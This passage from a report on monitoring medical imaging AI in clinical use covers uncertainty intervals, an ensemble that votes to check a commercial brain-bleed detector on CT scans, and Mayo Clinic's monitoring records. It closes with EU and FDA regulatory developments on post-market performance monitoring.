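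Coverage also depended on interval width. Intervals wider than 0.1 reached the target with every method, but narrower ones fell short with every method that produced any, so the intervals that looked most precise were the least reliable. PHiSeg, the best method overall, had the narrowest intervals, and even these came close to 90% coverage. Its estimates were off by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.072 for the separately trained networks, which reached the target but produced no intervals narrower than 0.1.

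For blurred or badly lit photographs, PHiSeg's estimates were often poor, but its intervals were wide and contained the true score. Other low-quality photographs had good outlines, so a filter that rejected every bad image would have required unnecessary new photographs of those patients. However, the training data included similar images, and the guarantee would not cover photographs from a new type of camera.

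### Five models vote on a commercial product

Many hospitals buy models whose internals they can't see. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, monitored one such product, which detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans and is cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its only outputs are a "bleed" or "no bleed" label and marks on suspicious slices. Their ensembled monitoring model consists of five neural networks trained for the same task on 18,370 public scans. Each network votes on every new scan, and the number that agree with the product indicates how much to trust the product's result.

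They tested it on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a bleed.

| Product's result | Votes | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five agree | 632 | 21 | 97% |
| Bleed | At least one disagrees | 151 | 39 | 79% |
| No bleed | All five agree | 847 | 117 | 88% |
| No bleed | At least one disagrees | 697 | 415 | 63% |

The product missed 532 bleeds, about 40% of the total. In 117 of these cases, all five networks missed the bleed too. Most errors with full agreement involved very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding, such as calcium deposits. Agreement methods in general are weak at detecting errors that all the models share. Here that weakness could do harm, because the monitor's advice to a radiologist would be to trust the product more.

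Fang and colleagues sorted the results into three groups. A result got increased confidence if all the networks agreed with it. A "bleed" result got decreased confidence if at most two networks agreed, and a "no bleed" result only if none did. All other results went into the middle group. Fang and colleagues then calculated how much accuracy would improve if radiologists reviewed all the results with decreased confidence and corrected every error among them. The gains below are relative to the product's own accuracy, and a false alarm is a review of a correct result.

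| Share of patients with a bleed | "Bleed": gain | "Bleed": false alarms | "No bleed": gain | "No bleed": false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The monitor is most useful for checking "bleed" results when bleeds are rare. If 5% of patients have a bleed, more than half of the product's "bleed" results would be false, and the votes identify many of them. The monitor is much less useful for finding missed bleeds. When 30% of patients have a bleed, about 15% of "no bleed" results are wrong, and the reviews correct only about a fifth of these errors.

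Monitoring takes less work when a product reports its own confidence. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* considers having radiologists review every result from another bleed detector whose confidence is below 60%. This would add 73 scans to their work and reduce missed bleeds from 19 to 16.

Fang and colleagues also suggest tracking agreement over weeks or months, since a change could mean the product has become less accurate, but they did not test this. A hospital would need new labelled scans to train a monitor for each task, though the benefits levelled off after about 10,000 scans.

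### Records from clinics

No published report seems to show a label-free monitor catching a real fall in a model's accuracy in a clinic. The closest is *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), which describes monitoring 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic that together run more than 10,000 times a week.

The simplest signal, the weekly number of runs, showed that two algorithms had stopped receiving scans. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer recognised those scans. Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, crashed increasingly often during 2024. The team traced the crashes to new CT scanners whose images were too large for the algorithm. When it failed, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to produce an outline, compared with 19 when they could start from the algorithm's version.

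The Mayo team found these faults without labels, but the algorithms had produced no output, which is much easier to notice than a plausible but wrong outline. To find wrong outlines, the team relies on error reports from staff and, for three algorithms, on outlines that specialists have corrected by hand.

Cook and colleagues note that few, if any, other articles describe practical experience with monitoring radiology algorithms. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists label-free performance estimation as a future direction. A hospital can confirm a correct alarm only by collecting labels afterwards, and few do so routinely, so missing records don't prove that such monitors fail. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly in charge of safety or quality in healthcare. Of these, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong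 or misleading in the past year, and another 35% were unsure.

Labels may become even scarcer if models report scans without a radiologist. Hospitals now find some errors by comparing a model's results with radiologists' reports. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this check is impossible when no radiologist reads the scan, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the model classifies as normal. This sample would also provide the labels needed for the prediction-powered monitor described earlier.

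### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale and to report serious incidents. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the main requirements for high-risk systems will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Some requirements will not apply to medical devices where device law already gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission must settle the details by 2 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*.

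In September 2025, the US FDA invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. The request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, covers ways to identify a decline in performance, such as detecting changes in inputs and outputs, but sets no regulatory expectations.

The FDA followed with a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about these devices before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which would make undetected declines in performance more dangerous. The discussion paper sets no requirements either, but Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA has made guidance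 on AI a priority for its 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA is also paying ECRI to track how AI devices perform in American hospitals, under a contract ECRI announced on 3 December 2026. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. It will analyse 12 months of data from those that take part and publish the results.
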